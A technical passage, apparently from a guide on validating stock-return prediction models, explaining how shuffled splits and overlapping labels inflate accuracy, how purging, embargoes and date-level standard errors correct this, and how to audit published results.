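The modeller then repeats all four steps for each later block, so the test covers the tuning as well as the forecasting. Purging removes a larger share of a short sample. Li estimates that five inner folds with a 60-day embargo would delete the equivalent of 51% of the 981 days, summed over the five runs, compared with 20% of the full 2,500 days. Using three inner folds would reduce the 51% to 31%.

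*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a method for building portfolios that don't depend on the direction of the market, uses a simpler form of nesting. Each of its 22 folds has 36 months for training, six for choosing the model and another six for testing, and the test periods together cover 2014 to 2024. *ORCA* avoids tuning by using the same random forest settings in all eight folds. This works only if nobody chose those settings using the test results.

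Repeated use also makes an outer test less reliable. If the modeller changes the features after a poor outer score and runs the test again, the outer data have become part of the tuning. Bailey and colleagues add that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the held-out years and may unintentionally design the strategy to suit them. For example, a modeller who chooses a defensive strategy because it would have survived 2008 has let the test data influence the design before running any code.

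## How much the reported scores change

Li's simulation compares five ways of splitting the same data. The data are pure noise, so the true score is zero, and any other score comes from chance or a fault in the test. The returns on 3,000 days are independent draws from a normal distribution, and each label is the sum of the next 20 returns. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the labels from four features, each an average of past returns in which a return's weight halves every 5, 10, 20 or 40 days. The table shows the average IC over eight runs, each with new random returns, and the corresponding accuracy.

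| Scheme | IC | Standard error | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 | 60.3% |
| Contiguous five-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 | 50.1% |
| Purged five-fold, 20 days deleted on each side | 0.000 | 0.012 | 50.0% |
| Walk-forward, ten blocks over the last half, 20-day gap | +0.017 | 0.015 | 50.5% |
| Last 20% of days as test set, 20-day gap | +0.044 | 0.028 | 51.4% |

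Shuffling caused nearly all of the false IC. Replacing the shuffled split with a contiguous one reduced it by 0.314. Purging reduced it by another 0.004, which is a third of the standard error and could easily be chance.

The two schemes at the bottom of the table cannot leak, because they train only on labels that were complete before the test began. Their higher scores are also due to chance. The last 20% of days is a small test set, so its score varies more. A standard error of 0.028 over eight runs means that a single run's score is typically about 0.08 away from zero, and a researcher with one history gets only one run. Ranking these schemes by score would therefore wrongly suggest that a clean hold-out leaks more than an unpurged cross-validation.

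### How quickly the false skill fades

Li also varied the distance between training and test data. For each test day, the model trained on all days more than g days away. The middle column below gives the correlation between the test label and the nearest training label, calculated as (H − d)/H.

| Days excluded on each side | Correlation with nearest training label | IC | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
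| 0 | 0.95 | +0.340 | 61.0% |
| 2 | 0.85 | +0.134 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 0.75 | +0.071 | 52.3% |
| 6 | 0.65 | +0.040 | 51.3% |
| 8 | 0.55 | +0.023 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.45 | +0.012 | 50.4% |
| 12 | 0.35 | +0.004 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.000 | 50.0% |
| 16 or more | 0.15 or less | about 0 | 50.0% |

With no gap, the IC is slightly higher than under shuffled five-fold cross-validation, because every neighbouring day is in the training set, whereas shuffling moves a fifth of them into the test set.

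The IC falls much faster than the label correlation. With two training days removed on each side of the test day, the nearest training label still has a correlation of 0.85 with the test label, but the IC has dropped by more than half. The model can no longer reliably find the nearby labels, because the fastest moving average has already changed after three days and an unrelated day from years earlier is often a closer match.

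The speed of this decline therefore depends on the features. If the only feature were a counter of trading days, the model would always copy the nearest date, and the false IC would follow the middle column down to the last overlapping day. With a 20-day horizon, the 16 days in the simulation don't justify purging fewer than 19.

### The same leak measured as forecast error

A small worked example in the temporalcv manual trains a random forest of shallow trees to predict one stock's return over the next five days, using about 1,000 days of synthetic returns with calm and volatile periods. The typical forecast error was 0.0303 under shuffled cross-validation and 0.0314 under purged cross-validation. By the manual's calculation, shuffling understated the error by 3.6%.

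One figure is the square root of the mean squared error across all five folds, and the other is the mean of the five folds' root mean squared errors. Calculating both the first way gives 0.0303 and 0.0316, a gap of 4.1%.

Return forecasts have so little skill that small changes in error matter. A 4.1% smaller error means about 8% less unexplained variance. If the purged model had no skill and its error equaled the spread of the labels, explaining 8% of the variance would correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, or 59% accuracy. A leak of the size that Li measured can therefore go unnoticed in a paper that reports only forecast errors.

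One random dataset isn't enough to establish the size of the effect, however. The error in the five purged folds ranged from 0.0254 to 0.0354, a range about eight times the gap between the two methods. The walk-forward error was 0.0376, higher than in any purged fold, but it came from five blocks of 50 days at the end of the sample. Since volatility differs between periods, most of that difference may be due to which days the walk-forward test covered.

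### What the edges of a test block are worth

Purging changed little in Li's simulation because only a small share of the days in a long test block are near its edges. With a 500-day test block, a 20-day horizon and training data on both sides, only the first 19 and last 19 test days, or 7.6% of the block, have labels that overlap a training label.

Suppose the model copies the nearest training label of the same stock and the returns are pure noise. For a test day that is d days from the nearest training day, the two labels have a correlation of (20 − d)/20, and Sheppard's formula gives the gain in accuracy over 50%:

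$$g(d) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{20-d}{20}\right).$$

The gain is 40 percentage points on the day next to the edge, 17 points ten days in, and 2 points on the 19th day. Adding up the 19 days gives

$$\sum_{d=1}^{19} g(d) \approx 3.4.$$

Each edge adds about 3.4 correct forecasts per stock, so a block with two edges gains 6.8. That raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in a 500-day block and by 11 points in a 60-day block.

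| Length of test block | Gain with training data on both sides | Gain with training data only before the block |
|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 250 days | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 125 days | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 60 days | 11 points | 5.7 points |
| 20 days | 27 points | 17 points |

The right-hand column applies to a walk-forward test with no gap between the training and test data. Without that gap, a model that retrains every month has an overlapping training label available on 19 of every 20 test days, despite the reputation of walk-forward tests for safety. If the model retrains daily, every test day immediately follows the training data, and copying the latest training label gives 90% accuracy on noise. Following the usual advice to retrain often therefore inflates the reported accuracy further when there is no gap.

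In five-fold cross-validation on the running example, the first and last blocks have only one edge each, so the average gain over all five folds is 1.1 points instead of 1.4.

These figures assume that the model always finds and copies the nearest label, which real models seldom do. Li's sweep allows a more realistic estimate. Interpolating between the measured gaps and summing over the days near the eight edges of five 600-day blocks gives a false IC of at most about 0.003, or 0.1 points of accuracy. The simulation's standard error was four times as large, so it could not have detected the benefit of purging. In principle, a model could do better than copying by working out the individual daily returns from successive labels, but a nearest-neighbour search or a decision tree cannot do this.

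Purging should therefore change the score by a fraction of a point when test blocks are long and have few edges. It removes only a few days of data, so there's little reason to skip it. Purging becomes essential in combinatorial purged cross-validation with 16 blocks of about 156 days each, where skipping it could raise the score by over 4 points for a block between two training blocks.

Purging does not make a shuffled split usable, though, because it removes almost all the training rows. In the running example, purging keeps a training row only if none of the 38 rows with overlapping labels from the same stock is in the test set. Under a shuffled five-fold split, each of those rows has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all 38 are is 0.8³⁸, or about 0.02%. Purging would cut 200,000 training rows to about 40.

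### Evidence from real stock prices

Few researchers have published an experiment that scores one model on the same stocks, using real prices, under shuffled, contiguous and purged splits. Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, for instance, compared splitting schemes on a simulated market. The closest study to this experiment is Schnaubelt's *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (2019).

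The data are daily returns of every stock that was in the S&P 500 between January 1990 and October 2015. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Schnaubelt drew a random stretch of 1,240 trading days and 250 random stocks from the index. The features are a stock's past returns over windows of 1 to 240 days, and the label is whether the stock beats the median stock on a single day. The first 240 days only supply features, which leaves 1,000 days.

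Schnaubelt trained a model on the first 800 of these days and tested it on the last 200 to measure the accuracy a trader would have had. Schnaubelt then estimated this accuracy from the first 800 days alone, using each splitting scheme in turn. The table shows how many percentage points too high each scheme's estimate was on average.

| Model | Shuffled | Contiguous | Contiguous with a gap | Walk-forward | Rolling origin |
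|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Small neural network | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The rolling-origin scheme is a walk-forward test that scores each model on all the later days instead of one block.

The splitting schemes rank in the same order as in Li's simulation. Shuffling inflates accuracy the most for every model, a contiguous split removes much of the excess, and adding a gap around the test block changes almost nothing. The random forest gains the most from shuffling, as expected from Roth's finding that flexible models benefit more from duplicated rows than logistic regression does.

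Even the forward-looking schemes, which cannot train on the future, gave scores that were too optimistic. This is probably because the patterns in the data weakened over time, making the last 200 days harder to predict than the 800 before them. The error from shuffling is therefore closer to the difference between the shuffled and walk-forward columns, which is 0.61 points for the random forest and 0.2 to 0.3 points for the other two models.

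Schnaubelt notes that models for this task typically reach about 54% accuracy, only four points better than guessing. An error of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of that margin, though it is much smaller than the ten points in Li's simulation.

Two features of the design keep the leak small. The labels cover one day, so neighbouring labels of the same stock share no returns and there is no overlap for a gap to remove. The labels are also relative to the median stock, which removes most of the market's movement. The remaining leak probably comes from links between stocks in the same sector on the same day, and from training on days with the same market conditions as the test days. The study is good evidence that shuffling inflates scores even in this favourable case. It gives little evidence of how much purging matters for 20-day labels on real stocks, and its 1,000 repetitions all come from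 the same 25 years, which contain only about five separate stretches of 1,240 days.

Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Financial Forecasting*, predict daily stock movements from news and prices. They describe a shuffled split, a single split by date and a rolling split, and warn that the first two tend to inflate accuracy. They report results only for the rolling split, so the paper doesn't show how large the inflation is. Their design also has a possible leak that no split can fix. The label is the difference between today's opening price and yesterday's closing price, and by their description both prices are among the features. A model could in principle calculate the answer by subtraction, although a logistic regression on the numerical features alone reached only 55%.

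Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much such faults can matter under a correct split. They kept one walk-forward test fixed, with yearly test periods from 2016 to 2024, and introduced one fault at a time into models for US and Chinese stocks. With clean data and a 20-day horizon, gradient-boosted trees on the US stocks had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.78. Using rolling averages centred on the day of prediction, which include some later days, raised it by 17.0. Assuming that the trader could buy at the opening price after seeing the whole day's prices raised it by 16.7.

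Some faults had little effect. Scaling the features with full-sample averages, a mistake that textbooks warn about, added just 0.04. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the split, so their results can't show how much shuffling would have added, but they do show that a walk-forward test does not protect against a feature that contains part of the label.

### When a purged score falls without a leak

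Adding purging and an embargo can lower the score even if the old score was not inflated. These steps delete the training days closest to the test period, and a model may do worse without those days for reasons unrelated to leakage.

Schnaubelt derives an approximation that separates these reasons for a simple case, a series in which each value depends on the one before with strength φ, and φ slowly changes over time. Leaving out a small correction for changes within the training period, the share of variance that the model explains in the test period is

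$$R^2 \approx \varphi_{\text{test}}^2 - (\varphi_{\text{test}} - \varphi_{\text{train}})^2 - \frac{1-\varphi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the best possible score. The middle term is the loss from training on a period when the pattern was different, and it usually grows with the distance between training and test data. The last term is the loss from having only n training observations.

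Suppose φ is 0.10 in the test period, averaged 0.08 over the 250 days just before it, and averaged 0.07 over the 250 days that ended 80 days earlier. A model trained on the later period explains 0.56% of the variance, and one trained on the earlier period explains 0.51%. The second score is 9% lower, although both models have the same amount of data and neither has a leak.

Purging changes the average conditions in the training data most for models that train on a short recent window. In five-fold cross-validation on ten years of data, the days around the test block are a small share of the training set, so removing them barely changes those conditions. A drop in the score after purging is then stronger evidence of leakage.

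The amount of data is easy to control for. The modeller deletes equally many training days far from the test block and compares the scores. In the running example, with days 1,001 to 1,500 as the test block, the comparison takes three runs:

1. Train on all usable days outside the test block, which are days 60 to 1,000 and 1,501 to 2,480.
2. Delete the 38 days that need purging and the 60 days of embargo, then train again.
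3. Restore those 98 days, delete 98 distant ones instead, such as days 60 to 108 and 2,432 to 2,480, and train again.

All three models are scored on the same 500 days, so much of the luck of the test period cancels out when their scores are compared. If the second and third scores are equally far below the first, the drop came from having less training data. If only the second score falls, the deleted days mattered because they were close to the test period. Some distant periods are more useful for training than others, so it's best to repeat the third run, deleting a different distant period each time.

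Researchers in other fields use similar controls. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, compares a model trained on comments from an earlier period with one trained on comments from the same period as the test. The researchers randomly cut the second training set to the size of the first and tested both models on the same comments. In finance, *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* keeps every training window at 500 days so that the amount of training data doesn't cause differences between test periods.

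Matching the number of deleted days does not separate leakage from the legitimate benefit of recent data, because both depend on how close the training days are to the test block. Deleting days 963 to 981 as well helps distinguish them, because a trader would already know those labels on day 1,001. If this second deletion lowers the score about as much as deleting days 982 to 1,000 did, the model was benefiting from recent data. If only the first deletion lowers the score, leakage is the better explanation.

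Overlapping labels can raise accuracy only on the first and last 19 days of the test block, whereas a model trained without recent data should also do somewhat worse in the middle. Scoring the 38 days at the edges separately from the 462 in the middle shows where accuracy fell. This works best when the modeller pools many test blocks, since the 38 days in one block contain at most two non-overlapping 20-day periods.

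## How many independent observations the data contain

A held-out test without leakage gives an unbiased score, but the score can be much less precise than the number of test rows suggests. Suppose a model in the running example trains on days 1 to 981 and gets 53% of its forecasts right on days 1,001 to 1,500, a period in which half the labels are "up". The test set has 50,000 rows. If they were independent, the standard error of the accuracy, meaning the typical gap between the measured and the true value, would be

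$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The score would be more than 13 standard errors above 50%, far too many for luck.

The 50,000 rows cover only 500 days of one market. The right standard error uses the effective number of observations, which is how many independent observations would give the same precision.

### The correction for overlapping labels

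Take a single stock first, and let ρ(d) be the correlation between the outcomes of two forecasts made d days apart. Li gives the variance of an average over T test days as approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + 2\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho(d)\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of one outcome. The factor 2 is there because each day has neighbours on both sides. For overlapping labels, ρ(d) is 1 − d/H up to the horizon and zero beyond it. At 20 days the correlations are 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0.05, and they add up to 9.5. In general they add up to (H − 1)/2, so

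$$1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{H-1}\left(1 - \frac{d}{H}\right) = 1 + (H - 1) = H.$$

Overlap therefore multiplies the variance of the average by 20. The 500 labels estimate the average only as precisely as 25 independent labels would, and 25 is the number of non-overlapping 20-day periods in 500 days. The labels contain only 519 different daily returns, most of them counted 20 times.

### The correction for correlated stocks

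Now take a single day and average over N stocks. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 0.3(N − 1))/N. An average of n independent outcomes would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of stocks:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + 0.3(N-1)} = \frac{100}{30.7} \approx 3.3.$$

Adding stocks barely helps, because n can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33, when the average correlation is 0.3. The table shows how the result depends on the average correlation, which changes a lot over time.

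| Average correlation | Effective stocks out of 100 | Effective stocks out of 500 | Standard error of accuracy (100 stocks, 500 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 3.7 points |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 points |
| 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 7.8 points |

The two corrections multiply because the correlation between different stocks' labels fades as the labels get further apart in time, in the same way as the correlation within one stock. The test set therefore has about 81 effective observations (25 × 3.26). The standard error is 0.5/√81, or about 5.5 points, so the 53% score is only about half a standard error above 50%. A model with no skill would do at least this well nearly 30% of the time.

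The test would need about 1,100 effective observations for a true accuracy of 53% to be two standard errors above 50%. At 3.26 effective observations per 20-day period, that is 27 years of test data.

### When the assumption fails

These figures are based on the assumption that hits (correct forecasts) are as correlated as the returns, but the correlation between hits also depends on the forecasts. If a model has no skill, two of its hits are correlated only to the extent that the two forecasts tend to match each other and the two outcomes do too.

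The assumption is most nearly true for a model that bets on the direction of the whole market. If the model predicts "up" for every stock on all 500 days, every hit depends on the same market movement. Even then, the assumption slightly understates the number of effective observations, because up/down labels are less correlated than the returns behind them. By Sheppard's formula, returns with a correlation of 0.3 give labels with a correlation of about 0.19. Using label correlations instead gives about 126 effective observations and a standard error of 4.4 points, so 53% accuracy is still within the noise.

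Market movements reduce the effective number of observations much less for a model that only ranks stocks within a day. Suppose the model always predicts "up" for 50 stocks and "down" for the other 50. When the market rises, the first group gains hits and the second loses them, so the market's effect on the day's accuracy largely cancels out. If the stocks' own movements are independent, all 100 stocks count as separate observations. The test set then has about 2,500 effective observations and a standard error of one point, so 53% accuracy would be three standard errors above chance. But real stocks in the same sector tend to move together, and a model that puts all the energy stocks on one side is making something closer to a single bet. The effective number for a ranking model is usually somewhere between these two extremes.

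Overlap also matters less when forecasts change quickly. Suppose returns are pure noise and the forecast is proportional to the stock's average return over the past 60 days. Overlap then multiplies the variance of the average product of forecast and return by about 18. With a 5-day average, the factor is only 4.6, because forecasts five or more days apart are unrelated even when their labels overlap.

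### Scoring by date

The modeller doesn't have to guess how correlated the hits are, because the daily scores show it:

1. Compute the accuracy or the rank IC across all 100 stocks on each of the 500 test dates.
2. Average the 500 daily scores.
3. Estimate the standard error of that average from the daily scores, allowing for correlation between dates up to at least 19 days apart.

Step 1 deals with the correlation between stocks. If the hits were independent, daily accuracy would have a standard deviation of 5 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 28 points, so a model that is right on 80% of stocks one day and 25% on another is making related bets. For this reason, Numerai tells its participants to treat each date as a single data point. It also computes many of its metrics per date.

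Economists use the same idea in the Fama–MacBeth method, which fits a separate regression across stocks on each date and takes the standard error from how much the slopes vary over time. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026), a study of whether opinions on financial social media predict returns, uses this method alongside a second design, which sorts the dates into groups, called vintages, whose return windows don't overlap, and runs one regression per vintage. Each of these regressions compares stocks only within a date, which removes the market's movement. The standard errors allow for dependence within a stock but not between stocks, so correlation between stocks in the same sector could still make the results look more precise than they are.

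For rare events, scoring each row also overstates the number of independent observations. Singh points out that one episode of explosive price growth produces up to 20 positive rows at a 20-day horizon. Singh therefore also reports the share of episodes that the model caught in advance, which was 42.5%.

### Allowing for overlap between dates

Step 3 has several versions. The simplest is to keep every 20th date, which leaves 25 daily scores whose labels don't overlap, and use the ordinary formula for the standard error. Because the starting day is arbitrary, it is better to report the average over all 500 dates and use the 25 only for the standard error. With only 25 scores, a result must be about 2.06 standard errors from chance, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

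The Hansen–Hodrick and Newey–West methods use all the dates. Both estimate the variance of the average as

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{L} w_d\,\gamma_d\right),$$

where γ₀ is the variance of the daily scores, γ_d is the covariance between scores d days apart, and L is the number of lags the modeller allows for. Hansen and Hodrick give every lag up to H − 1 full weight. This matches the overlap exactly, but the estimated variance can come out negative. Newey and West prevent that with weights that decline steadily, $w_d = 1 - d/(L+1)$, at the price of counting too little of the covariance.

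*Cross-Market Alpha* (2026), a test of short-term trading signals on US stocks, calculates how much Newey–West t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) are inflated when the number of lags equals the horizon. They are too large by a factor of about 1.17 at five days and 1.21 at 21 days, even if returns have no real pattern over time. Among 75 signals, the median t-statistic was 1.34 times as large at 21 days as at one day, and this inflation explains most of the increase. In the running example, raising the number of lags from 20 to 60 cuts the excess from 21% to about 6%, though the standard error estimate becomes noisier.

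A block bootstrap avoids choosing weights. The modeller draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until they have about 500 dates, computes the average score, and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of these averages is the standard error. Each block must include every stock on its dates, to preserve the correlation between stocks, and must be longer than the return horizon. *Accounting for News* (2026), a study of how news predicts returns, uses two-quarter blocks for one-month returns and blocks one quarter longer than the horizon for the longest horizons.

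The table compares typical results for the running example, assuming again that hits are as correlated as returns.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 rows treated as independent | 0.22 points |
| Corrected for overlap only | 1.0 points |
| Averaged by date, dates treated as independent | 1.2 points |
| Newey–West on daily scores, 20 lags | about 4.5 points |
| Bootstrap with blocks of 60 dates | about 5 points |
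| Hansen–Hodrick on daily scores, 19 lags | about 5.3 points |
| Every 20th date | 5.5 points |

Correcting for only one kind of dependence leaves the standard error about five times too small. The last four methods agree reasonably well, but each uses only 25 separate periods, so its estimate of the standard error could easily be off by a fifth.

*New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions* shows that one can quickly correct the ordinary t-statistic of a long-horizon regression by dividing it by the square root of the horizon. This reduces the t-statistic of the average by date from 2.4 to 0.54, which matches the earlier result. For a model whose forecasts change quickly, the correction would reduce the t-statistic too much.

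When the usual formulas are doubtful, simulation is more reliable. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026), which forecasts the extra amount investors pay for protection against volatility, simulates data with the same persistence as the real series but no predictability. In these simulations, a Newey–West t-statistic had to exceed a threshold between 2.13 and 2.73, depending on the horizon, to be significant at the 5% level. A modeller can likewise simulate many histories from the pure-noise variant of the running example, run the entire test on each, and count how often accuracy reaches 53%.

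These corrections also apply to comparisons between models. Chance affects the scores of two models tested on the same dates in much the same way, so the modeller should take the difference between their scores on each date and find the standard error of the average difference. This standard error is often still too large to show which model is better. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), the margin of error was about as large as the differences between the top-ranked models.

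### The dispute over long-horizon regressions

Economists met this problem decades ago in regressions that forecast the stock market several years ahead. Fifty years of data contain only ten separate five-year returns, so researchers measured a new five-year return every month to get more observations. This adds little when the predictor changes slowly. If the predictor has a correlation of 0.99 from one month to the next, as valuation ratios roughly do, the overlapping returns are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, according to a formula in the notes to *Long-Horizon Predictability*, by Boudoukh and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.7, they would be equivalent to about 110.

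In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008), Boudoukh and colleagues showed that regressions at different horizons also repeat much of the same evidence. For a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield, the coefficients estimated at one year and five years have a correlation of 94% when returns are not predictable. In 66% of 100,000 simulated 75-year histories without predictability, the coefficients rose or fell steadily from one year to five, the pattern that others had taken as evidence of predictability. Similarly, good accuracy at 5, 10, 20 and 60 days in a machine learning paper is not four separate confirmations.

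They then tested all five horizons jointly on US data from 1926 to 2004. When they used simulated distributions, none of the standard predictors was significant at the 10% level. Two newer predictors, both based on how much stock companies issue or buy back, were significant. The paper therefore weakens one kind of evidence for predictability but doesn't show that returns are unpredictable.

Cochrane, a leading defender of predictability, accepted that the standard errors were a problem but argued that the coefficients were too large to ignore. Responding in a 2020 paper, Boudoukh and colleagues derived how far small samples push the coefficients up and found that the bias grows as the horizon gets longer relative to the sample. After they corrected for it, the large, rising coefficients for 1947 to 2009 became small.

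Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (2022), in *Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests*, built a test that remains valid however persistent the predictor is. They found that several variables, including the earnings-to-price ratio, predict the market at short horizons in monthly data. The evidence weakened as the horizon grew and vanished with annual returns, which supports the sceptics of long-horizon predictability. In their simulations, valid tests also became less able to detect real predictability at longer horizons.

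### Average uniqueness and sample weights

Overlap also affects training, because a model can fit 20 near-copies of one event as if they were 20 independent observations. López de Prado measures overlap with average uniqueness. A label's uniqueness on a given day is one divided by the number of labels that include that day's return, and its average uniqueness is the mean over all the days it covers.

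MQL5's *MetaTrader 5 Machine Learning Blueprint (Part 5)*, a tutorial on a site for trading programmers, gives an example with three labels. Label A covers returns on days 1 to 3, label B on days 3 and 4, and label C on days 5 and 6.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Average uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | – | – | – | 5/6 |
| B | – | – | 1/2 | 1 | – | – | 3/4 |
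| C | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three values add up to about 2.6, so the labels count as about 2.6 separate labels. With a fixed horizon, the sum always equals the number of days the labels cover divided by H. For one stock's 500 test labels, the sum is 519/20, or about 26, close to the 25 found earlier.

The definition treats two labels as overlapping only if they share a return, so it counts labels of different stocks as unrelated. Adding up over 100 stocks would give 2,600 effective observations instead of 81, while treating all the stocks as one would give only 26. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of stock-ranking models, uses average uniqueness to estimate that about 7,400 overlapping positions are equivalent to about 84 independent ones.

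López de Prado recommends weighting training rows by the part of the return that belongs uniquely to them. Each daily return is divided by the number of labels that contain it, and a label's weight is the absolute value of the sum of these results over its days. The weights are then scaled to average one. If the returns of days 1 to 6 are 1%, 1%, 2%, 1%, −2% and −1%, labels A, B and C get weights of 3, 2 and 3 before scaling. Labels with a return near zero get little weight, which makes sense because their direction is almost arbitrary.

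With a fixed horizon, however, nearly every row has the same uniqueness, 1/20 in the running example, so weighting by uniqueness alone changes almost nothing. The weights above therefore depend mainly on the size of the return. Uniqueness matters more for triple-barrier labels, whose lengths vary. Neither kind of weight removes leakage caused by a bad train-test split.

### The sequential bootstrap

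A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which consists of rows drawn at random with replacement, and averages the trees' forecasts. Averaging helps only if the trees differ. If each tree's forecast has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of N trees has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

If the trees' predictions have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the variance by at most 10%, however many trees there are. Overlapping labels raise the correlation because two samples with different rows still contain nearly the same events.

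The sequential bootstrap draws rows one at a time and favours those that overlap least with the rows already drawn. Suppose the first draw in the example above is B. If drawn next, A would have an average uniqueness of 5/6, B 1/2 and C 1. Dividing each by their sum gives second-draw probabilities of 36% for A, 21% for B and 43% for C. The mlfinpy library, documented in *Data Sampling*, includes this method and can print the uniqueness of its samples alongside that of ordinary bootstrap samples.

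López de Prado says simulations show that the sequential draw significantly increases uniqueness, but drawing fewer rows per tree may give most of the benefit. An MQL5 test on the euro–dollar exchange rate in 2022 and 2023 compared four ways of drawing rows for the same type of tree. Nearly all of the reduction in correlation between trees came from drawing fewer rows per tree, in proportion to the average uniqueness, and the sequential draw added little. The test covers only one currency pair over two years, but drawing fewer rows also takes much less computation than the sequential draw. In the running example, it means drawing 5% of the training rows for each tree.

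### Why the out-of-bag score behaves like a shuffled split

A bootstrap sample as large as the training set leaves out about 37% of the rows on average, according to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014). The out-of-bag score tests each row using only the trees whose samples left it out, so the modeller needs no separate validation data.

The rows that each tree leaves out are scattered at random over all stocks and dates, as in a shuffled split. For any such row, there is about an 86% chance that the tree trained on the same stock one day earlier or later. On average, it also trained on about 63 of the 99 other stocks on the same day. A deep tree can therefore copy the labels of these related rows, and its out-of-bag accuracy will be well above 50% even on pure noise. Choosing the tree depth by this score does the same harm as tuning by shuffled cross-validation.

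Drawing fewer rows per tree reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. If each tree draws only 5% of the rows, the chance that it includes a day adjacent to a given left-out row falls to about 10%, but the chance that it includes at least one of the 38 rows with overlapping labels is still about 85%. The sequential bootstrap can make the leak worse. In MQL5's test, the out-of-bag score was most inflated when the sequential method drew as many rows as the training set contained. This is probably because the method spreads its draws evenly over time, so more left-out rows have a close neighbour in the sample.

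To get a usable score from the forest itself, the modeller would have to leave whole blocks of dates out of each tree's training data, purge the rows around them and score the tree only on those blocks. That amounts to purged cross-validation, which most software makes easier to run.

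## Auditing a reported accuracy

Most readers of a return-prediction paper have only its text. *Predicting Stock Price Changes Based on the Limit Order Book* (Zaznov, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) surveys models that forecast prices from market data. Of the 15 studies it lists from February 2005 to May 2008, 14 shared neither data nor code, and 13 ignored trading costs. A reader can still answer the most important questions from the text alone, and can often work out more from the printed numbers.

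### What to look for in the text

1. Find the horizon and how often the researchers take a label. A 20-day return measured every day overlaps with its neighbours, while one measured every 20th day does not.
2. Find how they assigned rows to the training and test sets. "80% for training and 20% for testing" leaves this open, and scikit-learn's standard function for such splits shuffles the rows unless the user turns shuffling off.
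3. Check whether one date can fall on both sides. This can happen even when the researchers split every stock by time. Suppose they cut each stock's own history at 80%. A stock with data from 2010 to 2024 then enters the test set in 2022, and one with data from 2020 to 2024 enters it in 2024. The second stock's returns for 2022 and 2023 are in the training set while the first stock is being tested on those years.
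4. Look for a gap between the training data and any test or validation data. For a 20-day label it should be at least 19 trading dates.
5. Count the test dates and divide by the horizon. A test year has 12 or 13 separate 20-day periods, so the accuracy for a single stock has a standard error of about 14 points. Adding correlated stocks reduces this much less than their number suggests.
6. Find the base rate, the share of "up" labels in the test set.

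The second question matters most, because a shuffled split inflates the score far more than a missing gap before a long test block.

A good description lets the reader work out how the folds fit into the calendar. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* reports a development period of 1,161 trading days and four folds, each starting 125 days after the previous one. Each fold spans 705 days, so four folds need 1,080 days. A fifth would bring the total to 1,205 days, which is longer than the development period.

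The lack of a gap is sometimes harmless. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) has four test rounds of about a year each, with no gap between them, but the organisers never release the labels of any round, so no model can train on them. One feature measures how widely past labels varied over two years, which could easily leak a label. It avoids this by using only labels from at least 21 trading days earlier, which are complete because the horizon is 20 days.

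### Tests to run on the code

If the code is available, five tests can show whether the procedure leaks. The table gives the results to expect in the running example.

| Test | Result without a leak | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replace returns with simulated noise | accuracy averages 50% over many histories | average clearly above 50% |
| Widen the gap from 0 to 40 days | little change, or a slow decline | steep fall within the first 20 days, then little change |
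| Split by row, then by stock, then by date block | similar scores | large drop from one split to the next |
| Predict the date from the features | close to guessing | far better than guessing, with training rows from the test dates |
| Always predict "up" | the model does clearly better | the model does no better, so it has shown no skill |

The noise test checks the most because it runs the entire procedure, including tuning. The simulated stocks should be correlated within each day, as real ones are, and the auditor has to rebuild both the labels and the price-based features from the simulated returns. An easy way to simulate the returns is to subtract each stock's average from its real returns and then shuffle the trading days, keeping all 100 stocks' returns for each day together. This preserves the correlation between stocks but destroys any pattern over time.

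Accuracy on a single noise history can shift by several points by chance, so it is weak evidence. Averaging over 100 histories reduces the standard error to a tenth of that for one.

Testing a procedure on shuffled labels hides the leak. After shuffling, labels on neighbouring days no longer resemble each other, so a model gains nothing by copying them. A leaky procedure would score 50% and appear sound.

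A related check compares the finished predictions with shuffled labels. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package for checking leakage, does this in its simulations without refitting the model. The check shows whether a score is above chance, but either a leak or real skill can produce such a score. The check can distinguish the two only when the outcome contains no signal, so the simulations are most informative in that case.

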